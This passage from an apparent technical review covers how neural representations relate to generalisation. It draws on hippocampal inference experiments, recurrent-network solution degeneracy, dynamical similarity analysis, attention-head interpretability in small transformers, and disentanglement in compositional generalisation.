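Damage to the hippocampus gives some causal evidence. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, a 2026 review, reports that such damage typically spares memory for the facts an inference starts from but impairs the inference itself. Patients showed a similar pattern in the inference-absent sessions, where they knew the responses but didn't generalise the switch.

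*Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues, 2024) combined lesions with recordings in mice. One lever gave a reward on 70 per cent of presses and another on 10 per cent, and these probabilities swapped without warning. A mouse that relearns changes its estimate only for the lever it has just pressed, whereas a mouse that infers the hidden state also changes its estimate for the other lever. Trained mice behaved more as if they were inferring. After the researchers destroyed excitatory neurons in the ventral hippocampus on both sides, the mice made fewer choices consistent with inference, and a relearning model described their behaviour better than before.

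In separate recordings of 592 neurons from three intact mice, a context decoder trained on one type of trial from each context also worked on the other type. The ventral hippocampus therefore contains an abstract code for context, and mice need this area for normal inference. But the same neurons also carried information about the choice and the expected outcome, and the lesions removed all of this information together. So the experiment can't show that mice need the abstract format in particular, although the title implies that they do.

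Ultrasound can temporarily disrupt a brain region, but it has the same limitation. Pan, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026), in *Causal role of human hippocampus in relational structure learning and inference*, found that ultrasound aimed at the hippocampus disrupted people's ability to infer new links in a set of relationships they had learned. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* (2026) reports that hippocampal activity in macaques tracked the probability of a reversal. Disrupting any of the three parts of the circuit studied impaired performance on reversal tasks, though in different ways.

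A more specific test would keep the information about context but vary the direction that encodes it from picture to picture. If the abstract format matters, subjects should still learn the responses in each context but have trouble generalising a switch across pictures. Researchers can do this in an artificial network, but no published experiment appears to have done it in a living brain.

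## Networks trained alike that extrapolate differently

Researchers can train 400 small recurrent networks in exactly the same way, which would be impossible with monkeys, and then test each one on inputs outside its training range. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) found that networks with equally low training error responded to such inputs in qualitatively different ways. They then tried to predict these differences from the networks' activity on familiar inputs. Image classifiers with equal accuracy can also differ in how they respond to unfamiliar inputs.

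The simplest example has two neurons and four weights. The activity starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) ten time units later. Training 10,000 such networks from random weights produced several kinds of solution, which all meet this requirement and differ only in what happens afterwards. In some networks the activity settles near the target. In others it keeps circling past the target, or passes through it and then fades to zero.

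### Three tasks and their extrapolation tests

Turner and colleagues next trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks:

- *Interval reproduction.* The network receives a "ready" pulse and, 20 to 50 time steps later, a "set" pulse. It has to wait for the same interval again and then produce a pulse of its own.
- *Delayed discrimination.* Two pulses of different strengths arrive with a variable delay between them, and the network reports which was stronger.
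- *Interval discrimination.* The network reports which of two intervals, each 10 to 30 steps long, was longer.

The extrapolation tests used longer intervals, stronger pulses and longer delays than the training had.

One network reproduced intervals by sending its activity along the same path twice, much like a countdown. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the "ready" pulse starts a count at 55, and the network responds when the count reaches 0. After t steps the count is 55 − t, and the "set" pulse must change it to t. This works for every trained interval. But if no "set" pulse arrives within 55 steps, the network responds anyway, before the interval it is meant to reproduce has ended. The real network made the same error when the intervals were long.

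Another network used separate regions of its activity space for the two waits. During the first wait, its activity followed an almost circular path, which it repeated on longer intervals. If one loop took 60 steps, the network would be in the same state after 90 steps as after 30, so it would respond to both intervals in the same way.

In both networks, activity on trained intervals already suggested what would happen on longer ones. Plots of activity on trained trials did not show other differences, such as one network responding a second time if it received a "set" pulse after its first response. In interval discrimination, the relation between activity on trained intervals and extrapolation was also less clear.

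### From networks to graphs

To sort the networks into types, Turner and colleagues reduced each one to a small directed graph. They let the network run without input until its activity slowed down or began to repeat. They then injected the task's pulses at suitable points along this path and followed each new path in the same way. Where two paths converged, they merged them. For activity patterns h₁ and h₂, their measure of convergence was

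2‖h₁ − h₂‖ / (q₁ + q₂),

where q₁ and q₂ are the distances that the activity moves in the next time step. Two patterns therefore count as close if the gap between them is small compared with one step.

Finally, they simplified the graph until each node stood for a region of activity with one output and the same input-dependent past and future. Each edge represents either the passage of time or an input pulse. Cyclic activity becomes a node with a time edge back to itself. In the countdown network, the "set" edge leads back to the node it starts from. The graphs omit how long each step takes. A different threshold for merging paths would give finer or coarser types.

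A few graphs described most of the networks. But drawing them requires running a network for far longer than a trial, which is impossible with a brain, so the researchers tried to predict each network's graph from its activity on trained trials alone. They measured the curvature and speed of the activity's path, the angle between the paths in different parts of the trial, and how widely a plane could separate those paths. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 90 per cent of the networks and used it to predict the graph type of the rest.

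They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The table includes two other architectures, GRUs and LSTMs, which have gates that control how long a unit keeps information.

| Task and architecture | Share of networks covered by the most common graphs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction, plain networks | 93% (4 graphs) | 0.37 |
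| Delayed discrimination, plain networks | 69% (8 graphs) | 0.46 |
| Interval discrimination, plain networks | 88% (4 graphs) | 0.45 |
| Interval reproduction, GRUs | 87% (5 graphs) | 0.61 |
| Interval reproduction, LSTMs | 87% (5 graphs) | 0.52 |

These scores, from Turner and colleagues, are well above chance but far from perfect. If guessing were right 40 per cent of the time, a kappa of 0.37 would mean 62 per cent accuracy. Some errors may be unavoidable. In interval reproduction, the classifier confused the two most common types, which behave similarly during the trained intervals and differ only after the response.

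The result is only partly about geometry, because the predictors also included speed. The classifier also needed hundreds of networks of known type. A neuroscientist studying two monkeys has no such collection and would have to assume that a classifier trained on artificial networks also works for brains.

How much the solutions vary depends on the task. On context-dependent integration, where the network adds up one of two input streams according to a cue, all the networks learned the same basic mechanism and differed only in degree. Turner and colleagues measured the participation ratio and several other properties of these networks, and none correlated significantly with the networks' errors on unusual inputs. They suggest that tasks requiring an informative output at every moment allow less varied solutions than tasks requiring one only at the end.

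Architecture matters too, since the most common GRU solution to interval reproduction occurred in none of the 400 plain networks. Networks with the same architecture can also reach different solutions on tasks with continuous output. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms and found that the mechanism for a given switch varied between training runs.

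### The same points with different dynamics

Most measures of representational geometry ignore how activity moves from one pattern to the next. Two networks can therefore look identical on these measures at every moment but work differently over time, as with networks that use the shifting and alternating strategies for working memory.

Suppose two networks have to remember an angle θ during a delay. In the *holding* network, the activity pattern stays at (cos θ, sin θ). In the *rotating* network, it moves 30 degrees round the circle at each time step. At any step, the dot product between the patterns for two angles θ and θ′ is cos(θ − θ′) in both networks, so their similarity matrices and participation ratios are the same. If training always uses a delay of 12 steps, the rotating network's activity makes one full turn, and the same fixed readout works for both networks. After 15 steps, that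 readout is still correct for the holding network but is off by 90 degrees for the rotating one.

Measuring dimensionality can also miss a change of mechanism. In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied linear networks that had to reproduce a number after a fixed delay. When large weights were penalized, the best networks held the number along one direction. When activity was penalized, they passed the number along a chain of directions and amplified it along the way, so activity was high only around the time of the readout. Networks of this second kind would give the wrong answer after a different delay.

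Yet the participation ratio of the activity barely changed between these extremes, because activity is amplified along the chain. If activity triples at each step along a chain of five directions, for example, the variances are 1, 9, 81, 729 and 6,561, and the participation ratio is only 1.25, compared with 1 for a network that holds the number along a single direction. The early directions have low variance but are still essential, because any disturbance there grows before it reaches the output. When Qian and Pehlevan also required robustness to noise, the participation ratio did rise as activity was penalized more heavily, so the measure does sometimes reflect the change.

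### Dynamical similarity analysis

Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced *dynamical similarity analysis* (DSA) in 2023 to compare how activity evolves instead of where it lies. The method first combines each activity pattern with several earlier ones into a longer list, called a delay embedding. In this larger space, a linear rule can often approximate the dynamics of a nonlinear network. The method then fits a matrix A that predicts the next list from the current one. Finally, it compares the matrices of two networks after rotating or reflecting one to match the other as closely as possible:

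d = min over C of ‖A₁ − C·A₂·C⁻¹‖,

where C is a rotation or reflection and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The angle example doesn't need the delay embedding. The holding network's matrix is the identity, since the next pattern equals the current one, and the rotating network's matrix is a rotation by 30 degrees. No choice of C makes the two matrices equal, and the distance between them is 0.73. DSA therefore separates two networks that have the same similarity matrix at every step.

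A DSA distance depends on settings such as the length of the delay embedding, so distances are comparable only when these settings are the same. The fitted matrix can also reflect changes caused by the inputs rather than by the network itself. *Beyond DSA* (2026) proposes an alternative based on *conjugacy*, which holds between two systems if an invertible change of coordinates turns the motion of one into the motion of the other.

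### What makes networks more alike

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) used DSA to study why some sets of networks vary more than others. They call the variation among networks that solve the same task *solution degeneracy*. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: remembering the latest input on several channels (the flip-flop task), delayed discrimination, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. Each condition had 50 networks with different random initializations, and training stopped when the error reached a fixed threshold.

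They measured the spread in three ways:

- *Behaviour.* They doubled the length of the trial, or of the delay in delayed discrimination, and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
- *Dynamics.* They averaged the DSA distance over all pairs of networks.
- *Weights.* They compared recurrent weight matrices after renumbering the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible.

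| What increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Richness of learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Network size | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The contravariance principle holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions. The effect of task complexity supports this principle for dynamics and behaviour but not for weights. The effect of size is consistent with proofs that wider networks can compute the same function with more geometries, because Huang and colleagues studied only networks produced by training. They also held the richness of learning constant as size increased. Without this control, larger networks tend to learn more lazily, which can make their dynamics less alike.

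In the second row, richer learning made the networks' dynamics more similar on the training task but their errors on longer trials more variable, so similar activity on the training task may not predict similar extrapolation. Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the average error on longer trials also rose.

Their measure of behaviour is also coarse and may miss the qualitative differences that Turner and colleagues saw. A network that always answers one unit too high has the same squared error as one that always answers one unit too low, so the standard deviation would not distinguish them.

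Huang and colleagues also compared the networks with a static measure, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions along which two networks' activity is most strongly correlated and treats every moment as an independent sample. The spread on this measure did not consistently follow the spread in dynamics. Under DSA, two sets of trajectories from the same network were about ten times closer than trajectories from different networks, so sampling noise alone does not explain the DSA differences.

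### Searching for unusual solutions

On some tasks, standard training keeps finding the same solution. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed a way to find others. They first train a reference network, then train a new one to minimise

task error + λ · S,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and S is the share of the reference network's activity that a linear map can predict from the new network's activity. They penalise a third network for similarity to both earlier ones.

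The penalty depends on how well the new network's activity predicts the old network's. If it depended on the reverse, a network could lower the penalty by keeping the old solution and adding a large amount of irrelevant activity that the old activity can't predict. Qian and Pehlevan also exclude the part of the activity that the readout uses, because any two networks with correct outputs must share it.

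They tried this on context-dependent integration, the flip-flop task and MemoryPro, in which the network remembers an angle until a cue disappears. For each task they compared two alternative networks with 40 standard ones, whose initial weights were drawn at four different scales. In MemoryPro, the standard networks held each angle at its own stable point on a ring. In the first alternative network, the activity rotated during the delay while the angles stayed in order, much like the rotating network in the example above.

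DSA also distinguished these networks, with a map based on DSA distances placing the alternative networks far from the standard ones. A separate search for fixed points, where activity would stay still without input, confirmed the difference. It found the expected ring in the standard networks, but only a line of unstable points in the first alternative. These results don't show that DSA can detect what static measures miss, because the penalty had also made the networks' activity patterns differ.

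The standard networks usually did better under the training conditions, so the two kinds of network were not exactly equal in score. Under harder conditions the order sometimes changed:

- In context-dependent integration, the second alternative was moderately better than the standard networks when the input was very noisy.
- In the flip-flop task, the second alternative also had a moderate advantage at high noise.
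- In MemoryPro, the first alternative was significantly better when both noise and memory load were high, but significantly worse when the memory load was low. The second alternative never did better than the standard networks.

These results show that the alternative solutions are functionally different from the standard one, and that a set of standard networks can poorly represent the possible ways of solving a task. They can't establish that unusual solutions generalise better, because there were only two alternative networks per task and many test conditions.

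### Attention patterns and ambiguous rules

Small language transformers trained on ambiguous data can also learn different rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 of them to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses. The training data fitted two rules. The *counting* rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The *nesting* rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones. Every training string satisfied both or neither. The test strings, such as "())(", satisfied only the counting rule.

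All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings like those in training. On the test strings, most of them clustered around one rule or the other. A third, smaller cluster of models accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. These models can't have used this shortcut on strings like those in training, because it would have misclassified half the strings they had to reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early in training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

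To predict which rule a model would apply, the researchers examined its attention heads, each of which has its own set of attention weights. They looked for heads that tracked violations of the nesting rule. For such a head there is a threshold t such that

attention to position j ≥ t exactly when closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to j,

or exactly when they do not. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the training-like strings that contained both kinds of position. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the test strings. The heads also improved predictions based on training settings such as the number of layers, which matters because no one-layer model learned the nesting rule.

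This interpretability evidence is not geometric, because an attention pattern shows which parts of an input a head draws on, not how the activity patterns for different inputs are arranged. The result supports the idea that a network's internal activity on familiar inputs can help predict its behaviour on new ones, but it is not evidence that dimensionality or disentanglement can do so. The method has one advantage over the classifier used by Turner and colleagues, because the researchers could guess the rule from what a head tracked without first training a classifier on networks whose types they knew.

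Li and colleagues studied 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions. The training sentences were consistent with two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or use the sentence's structure to choose which auxiliary to move. For "The child who is reading has finished", the first rule gives a question starting with "Is", and the structural rule gives one starting with "Has". Here too, a hierarchical attention pattern on training-like sentences predicted that a model would apply the structural rule to new ones.

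But a head whose presence predicts a rule does not necessarily implement that rule. Disabling the relevant heads in the question models did not change behaviour on new sentences. In the parenthesis models, some types of violation-tracking head suppressed the nesting rule that their presence predicted. The effects of disabling a head were also only weakly correlated between training-like strings and test strings, so even a causal experiment on familiar inputs may be a poor guide to what a head does on new ones.

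## Disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations and tasks

Many researchers expect a network with a disentangled code to handle new situations better than a network without one that has the same training score. If shape and colour have separate directions in the activity space, whatever the network learns about shape should apply to objects of any colour. Experiments have given conflicting results, partly because they test different things. Some train only a new readout and leave the network unchanged. Others test the whole network on a combination of familiar features, such as a red triangle, that was absent from training.

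### Abstract codes from many tasks

Experiments with new readouts make the best case for disentanglement. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, used stimuli with five continuous *latent variables*, the underlying properties that generate each stimulus, such as the colour and shape of a berry. An input network first scrambled these variables. In the resulting code, each stimulus activated about 4 per cent of the units, and the participation ratio rose from 5 to about 190. A second network learned several yes-or-no tasks at once from this code. Each task divided the space of latent variables with a randomly chosen flat boundary.

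Johnston and Fusi then examined the last layer before the outputs. In one test, which resembles CCGP, they trained a linear decoder on a new task using stimuli from one half of the space and tested it on the other half. In a stricter test, they fitted a linear regression to recover the value of a latent variable on one half and tested it on the other.

When the network was trained on a single task, its activity collapsed onto one line and the decoders did poorly. With eight tasks, the decoders were over 90 per cent accurate. With nine, the regression explained more than 80 per cent of the variance, which is surprising because the network had received only yes-or-no labels. With ten, a decoder could learn new tasks from a few examples nearly as well as one that received the latent variables directly.

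This happens because the tasks share structure. The correct labels for a stimulus z are sign(Az), where each row of the matrix A defines one task. Az varies in at most five independent directions, however many tasks there are, because z has five components. Taking the sign adds some variation, but the labels still vary mostly in about min(P, 5) directions, where P is the number of tasks. Training strengthens this shared part of the activity because that part helps with all the tasks.

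Tasks without shared structure had no such effect. Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid of chambers and randomly labelled each chamber "yes" or "no", so the labels for one task had little relation to those for another. Networks that learned only these grid tasks did not develop a strongly abstract code, but networks that learned 15 of the original tasks did, even when they also learned 45 grid tasks.

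Shared structure between tasks may not help people at first. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues found that people who trained on tasks with similar low-dimensional structures performed worse than people whose tasks had different structures, although practice narrowed the gap.

Johnston and Fusi trained their networks on stimuli from the whole space, including the half they held out when training the decoder.

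### A formula for the error of a new readout

Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived a formula for how well a new readout will perform. They too assume tasks that divide a space of latent variables with random flat boundaries. The readout learns each task from p labelled examples with a simple *Hebbian* rule. It adds up the activity patterns of the "yes" examples, subtracts those of the "no" examples, and uses the result as its weights. The expected share of new stimuli that it gets wrong, averaged over tasks, is

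E = (1/π) · arctan √( π/(2p·c²·PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1 ).

The quantities c, PR, f and s are geometric properties of the activity that depend on three covariance matrices: Ψ among the neurons, Φ between the neurons and the latent variables, and Ω among the latent variables. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and N = Ψ − ΦΩ⁻¹Φᵀ is the covariance of the noise, meaning the activity that the latent variables don't explain.

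- *Neural–latent correlation*, c = Tr(ΦΦᵀ) / (Tr Ψ · Tr Ω), measures how strongly single neurons vary with the latent variables overall.
- *Neural dimension*, PR, is the participation ratio of the activity, noise included.
- *Signal–signal factorisation*, f = (Tr ΦΦᵀ)² / (Tr Ω · Tr(ΦᵀΦΩ⁻¹ΦᵀΦ)), measures disentanglement. It reaches its maximum of 1 when independent variables have perpendicular directions and take up equal variance.
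- *Signal–noise factorisation*, s = (Tr ΦΦᵀ)² / (Tr Ω · Tr(ΦᵀNΦ)), is high when little of the noise lies along the directions that code the variables.

Raising any of the four lowers the error if the others stay the same. Correlation and dimension matter most when examples are scarce, because their term shrinks as p grows. The two factorisation terms determine the error that remains however many examples the readout gets.

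For example, suppose ten independent latent variables, each with a variance of 1, drive one neuron each, and every neuron has independent noise with a variance of 0.25. Then Tr(ΦΦᵀ) = 10, Tr Ψ = 12.5 and Tr Ω = 10, so c = 10/(12.5 × 10) = 0.08. The other properties are PR = 10, f = 1 and s = 4. With 100 examples,

E = (1/π) · arctan √(0.245 + 1 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.195,

or 19.5 per cent. Now group the variables into five pairs and tilt the directions within each pair until they are 60 degrees apart instead of 90. This leaves c and s unchanged but lowers f to 0.8 and PR to 8.6.

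| Training examples | Error, perpendicular directions | Error, directions 60 degrees apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 19.5% | 23.1% |
| Unlimited | 14.8% | 19.6% |

The overlap raises the error by 1.5 percentage points with ten examples and by almost 5 with unlimited examples. Some of this increase is due to the simple Hebbian readout. Without noise, that readout would still have an error of about 15 per cent because of the overlap, but a decoder that learned to subtract one variable's contribution from another's would make no errors. Wakhloo and colleagues also tried a more powerful linear classifier, and its errors correlated strongly with those of the Hebbian readout in all their data.

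### Tests on networks, monkeys and rats

The derivation assumes Gaussian activity and large numbers of neurons, latent variables and examples. In simulations for an earlier version of the paper, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) found that the formula also works with few examples. They then tested it on non-Gaussian data.

In a feedforward network trained on 500 tasks over 40 latent variables, the predicted errors closely followed the measured ones from layer to layer. The error often changed little between a linear step and the ReLU after it, even though the ReLU sharply changed the geometry by raising the dimension and lowering the correlation. The next linear step reversed both changes. Two codes can therefore support new tasks about equally well for different geometric reasons.

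A network that locates 12 points on a mouse's body in photographs was a harder case, because the positions of body parts are far from Gaussian. The predicted errors were slightly off in absolute terms but explained 98.8 per cent of the variance in the measured errors.

The formula was also accurate for recordings from two macaques that looked at objects of varying size, position and angle. The error was lower in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier visual area. The clearest geometric difference between the two areas was in signal–noise factorisation, so the inferior temporal cortex seems to better separate irrelevant variation from the directions that code the latent variables.

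Wakhloo and colleagues also analysed recordings from eight rats that learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze over eight sessions. They trained readouts of position and velocity on activity in the prefrontal cortex and in CA1, a part of the hippocampus. Readout error explained about half the variance in the rats' performance from session to session. The participation ratio of all the activity, a measure of its dimensionality, fell over the first four sessions and then began to rise, but the dimensionality of the part related to position and velocity increased throughout. A fall in overall dimensionality early in learning can therefore hide a growing representation of the task.

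The theory predicts this growth for an optimal code. With few examples, the optimal code concentrates on the most informative variables, because a readout can't yet learn what the others contribute. As examples accumulate, the optimal code gives more of its variance to the less informative variables.

None of these tests covers new stimuli that differ systematically from the readout's training examples. Wakhloo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

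### Combinations that the network never saw

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, withheld combinations from the whole network. They used *variational autoencoders*, which compress each image into a few noisy numbers and then rebuild the image from them. Some versions have a penalty that encourages these numbers to vary independently, which tends to make the code more disentangled. One set of images showed flat shapes that varied in shape, size, rotation and position. The other showed coloured objects in a coloured room. There were three kinds of test:

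- *Recombination to element* withholds one small corner of the space, such as ellipses of a particular size and rotation at the bottom right.
- *Recombination to range* withholds every image that combines certain values of two features, such as all squares on the right-hand side, or all oblong objects in half of the colour range. The network still sees squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
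- *Extrapolation* withholds some values of a feature altogether, such as everything on the right-hand side.

Montero and colleagues scored disentanglement by using regression to predict each feature from the compressed code. The score is high when each number in the code helps predict only one feature.

The disentanglement score was unrelated to whether a network could rebuild the withheld images. In recombination to element, the networks could do so whether or not their codes were disentangled. None could in recombination to range or extrapolation. Montero and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on the similarity between the withheld images and the training images, which is greatest when few combinations are withheld.

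This score is stricter than the geometric definition of disentanglement. If we rotate the square from the four-stimulus example by 45 degrees, CCGP is still perfect, but each unit now depends on both shape and colour, so the score would be low. Some networks with low scores may therefore have had separate directions for the features. But Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder on the true feature values, which are disentangled by either standard. Its numerical error was lower than the other networks', but it still failed to draw the withheld combinations.

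Disentanglement did affect the type of mistake. In the test with squares withheld from the right-hand side, networks with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while those with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape they had seen there. The disentanglement score was therefore related to how networks behaved on new inputs, but not to whether they got them right.

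A harder training task didn't improve generalisation either. The network had to change one feature of an image to match a second image, which requires treating the features separately. In the recombination-to-range condition, its disentanglement score was 0.71, but its error (negative log-likelihood) rose from 50 on training images to 346 on withheld ones.

*Lost in Latent Space* (2022) suggests that the successes earlier studies reported with disentangled codes may have come from the easiest kind of test, in which only a few combinations were missing.

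### How a disentangled code breaks down

Later work examined why a network can fail on new combinations even when its input is perfectly disentangled. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw a blurred spot at coordinates (x, y), given to the networks on separate input units. The training set included every x and every y but no images with the spot in a central region. When asked for a spot in this region, the networks drew several spots, in a pattern close to a sum of the training images that shared its x or its y.

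To find where the separation was lost, Liang and colleagues used the matrix G = JᵀJ, which also served to compare the intrinsic geometry of rich and lazy networks. Their factorisation score at each point is

1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy).

Here g_xx and g_yy are the squared rates at which the activity moves when x or y changes, and g_xy is the dot product of the two movements. The score is 1 when the movements are perpendicular and 0.5 when they are equal and parallel. The score declined from layer to layer as the later layers mixed the coordinates again, and the activity became especially distorted in the withheld region.

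Two changes each allowed the networks to draw spots in the withheld region after relatively little training. One was to change the architecture, with added regularisation, so that the network had to turn each coordinate into a pattern of pixels before combining them. The other was to choose training images that had the same effect.

An encoder can also fail on new combinations. Suppose a network trained on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles places them at three corners of a square. This arrangement doesn't determine where the network will put a red triangle. One network might put it at the fourth corner, and another might put it at the red circle's corner. The two networks have identical geometry on the training stimuli, but a readout for shape would classify the red triangle correctly only in the first.

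*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations as unclear. It focuses on interacting features, which are especially difficult for existing methods.

### Separation by design

If networks don't keep features separate on their own, designers can build the separation in. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, tested this approach on image classifiers that had to name every labelled attribute of an image correctly. They first measured how much the difficulty depends on the similarity between test and training images, by varying how many attributes a test image could share with its closest training image. This experiment covered more than 5,000 trained models and six datasets.

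No model handled entirely new attribute values properly, and almost all were perfect on familiar combinations. Between these extremes, accuracy generally rose with the number of shared attributes. On two of the datasets, most models were close to 100 per cent accurate when at least two attributes matched but performed poorly when only one matched. This agrees with Montero and colleagues' explanation that networks rely on overall similarity.

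Camposampiero and colleagues then compared an ordinary classifier, ResNet-18, with two modified designs. One gives each attribute its own first layer and shares the rest of the network. The other gives each attribute a whole network of its own. Accuracy on new combinations was as follows for four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
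| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Separate first layers increased the number of parameters by only 6 to 16 per cent, compared with 300 to 600 per cent for separate networks. Both designs helped considerably, though accuracy remained far from perfect. Because the comparison is between architectures, it doesn't show whether a geometric score could have predicted which of several networks with the same architecture would generalise best.

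### A theorem about linear, perpendicular codes

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, come closer to testing that. They ask what geometry a fixed encoder must have for linear readouts trained on some combinations of feature values to work on all of them. For k features with two values each, they consider training sets that contain either slightly more than half of the 2ᵏ combinations, or one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single feature. They require readouts trained on any valid training set to be correct on every combination, and to assign the same probabilities as readouts trained on any other valid set.

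Under standard training, these requirements force the activity for every combination to be a sum of one vector per feature,

z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k,

and the change in activity from switching one feature must be perpendicular to the change from switching any other. The converse also holds, so this geometry is both necessary and sufficient under these conditions.

The square satisfies both conditions. The slanted version from the discussion of equivalent networks, with patterns (x + y, y), is also a sum of vectors, but its directions aren't perpendicular. A maximum-margin decoder for shape classifies the blue triangle correctly when it is trained without the blue triangle, but misclassifies the blue circle as a triangle when it is trained without the blue circle. A slanted code can therefore generalise from some training sets but not others, and the theorem requires it to generalise from all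 of them.

Uselis and colleagues then examined pretrained image encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They scored how much of the activity a sum of feature vectors could explain, where 1 means all of it. The trained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and random baselines scored between 0.12 and 0.42. Directions for different features were also closer to perpendicular in the trained encoders than in an untrained one, with average cosines of about 0.1 compared with 0.32.

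On all three datasets, encoders with higher scores were more accurate on new combinations. The readouts were trained on only 10 per cent of the combinations, but the trend held across a wide range of training fractions. This is good evidence that linear, perpendicular codes are associated with better generalisation. However, the encoders were fixed, and the score averages over all the combinations in a dataset, not just those used to train the readouts. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover what happens in practice, where an encoder learns once from a single dataset.

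### Four architectures and unseen rules

Networks may also have to generalise to an abstract relation that they haven't learned. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) studies this with SimplifiedRPM, a task based on the Raven's Progressive Matrices reasoning test. The network sees a row of three panels that follows a rule, such as "the shape stays constant", and has to choose which of two other rows follows the same rule.

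Shang and colleagues trained networks to classify rows by 35 of 40 rules, then tested them on the other five. In the test, a network's choice was the row whose activity pattern was closer to that of the sample row. They repeated this with 15 different selections of rules for each of four architectures. All four did better than chance. The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), which applies a shared relational module across attributes, generalised best. A vision transformer came second, followed by ResNet-50 and the Wild Relation Network, which had similarly high errors.

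The patterns for all the rows that follow one rule form a cloud. For trials in which rule A is correct and rule B is the alternative, the theory predicts

error = H(SNR), SNR = (signal + bias) / √(1/D + overlap),

where H(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. The terms are:

- *Signal*, the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, divided by the mean squared radius of cloud A.
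- *Bias*, the squared radius of cloud B divided by that of cloud A, minus 1.
- *D*, the participation ratio of cloud A.
- *Overlap*, the extent to which the two clouds spread along the line between their centres.

For all four architectures, the measured errors lay close to the predicted curve. Training increased the signal in every architecture. It also raised D and reduced the overlap in three of them, but in SCL it lowered D and increased the overlap. SCL generalised best because its increase in signal was especially large.

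Dimensionality (D) alone did not reliably predict error. In ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, rules about progressions had the lowest D even though their errors were low. The signal accounted for most of the differences between rule types. Accuracy on trained rules was also not always a good predictor of error on new ones. The networks learned arithmetic rules better than logical ones, but three of the four architectures had their highest errors on new arithmetic rules.

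Shang and colleagues also trained SCL to maximise the SNR directly. Its average error on unseen rules was 16.2 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the error after standard training. But the clouds had more dimensions and overlapped less, so similar accuracy on unseen rules again accompanied different geometries.

On 13 pairs of rules, 25 people made errors on 27.0 per cent of trials, and SCL on 26.8 per cent. SCL's errors correlated with human errors (0.62) and with human response times (0.90). This suggests that the same rules are difficult for people and SCL, but it doesn't show that they use the same strategy.

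### New readouts and new inputs

The results for and against disentanglement conflict less than they appear to. When the network already produces an orderly pattern for each stimulus, a disentangled code helps a linear readout learn from a few examples and generalise to other conditions. Montero and colleagues' networks had the harder task of encoding or drawing a combination that had never influenced their weights. A disentangled code for the training images doesn't guarantee that the network will encode a new image correctly, or that its later layers will keep the features separate.

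Wakhloo and colleagues calculated their four properties from activity on the same kinds of stimuli that they used to test the readouts, and Shang and colleagues' predictions depend on the clouds for the unseen rules. These theories can explain why a network generalises once we have recorded its activity on the new inputs. To predict whether it will generalise from activity on training inputs alone, we must also assume that the geometry will stay the same on the new ones.

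The two tests proposed for the monkeys in the stay-or-shift study differ in how certain their predictions are. Giving the familiar cues new meanings would require only a new readout, so Monkey 1's geometry supports a fairly direct prediction. The prediction that Monkey 2 would learn new cues faster is less certain, because the monkey must connect each new cue to its code for the rule before that code can help.

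## Image classifiers with equal accuracy and unequal transfer

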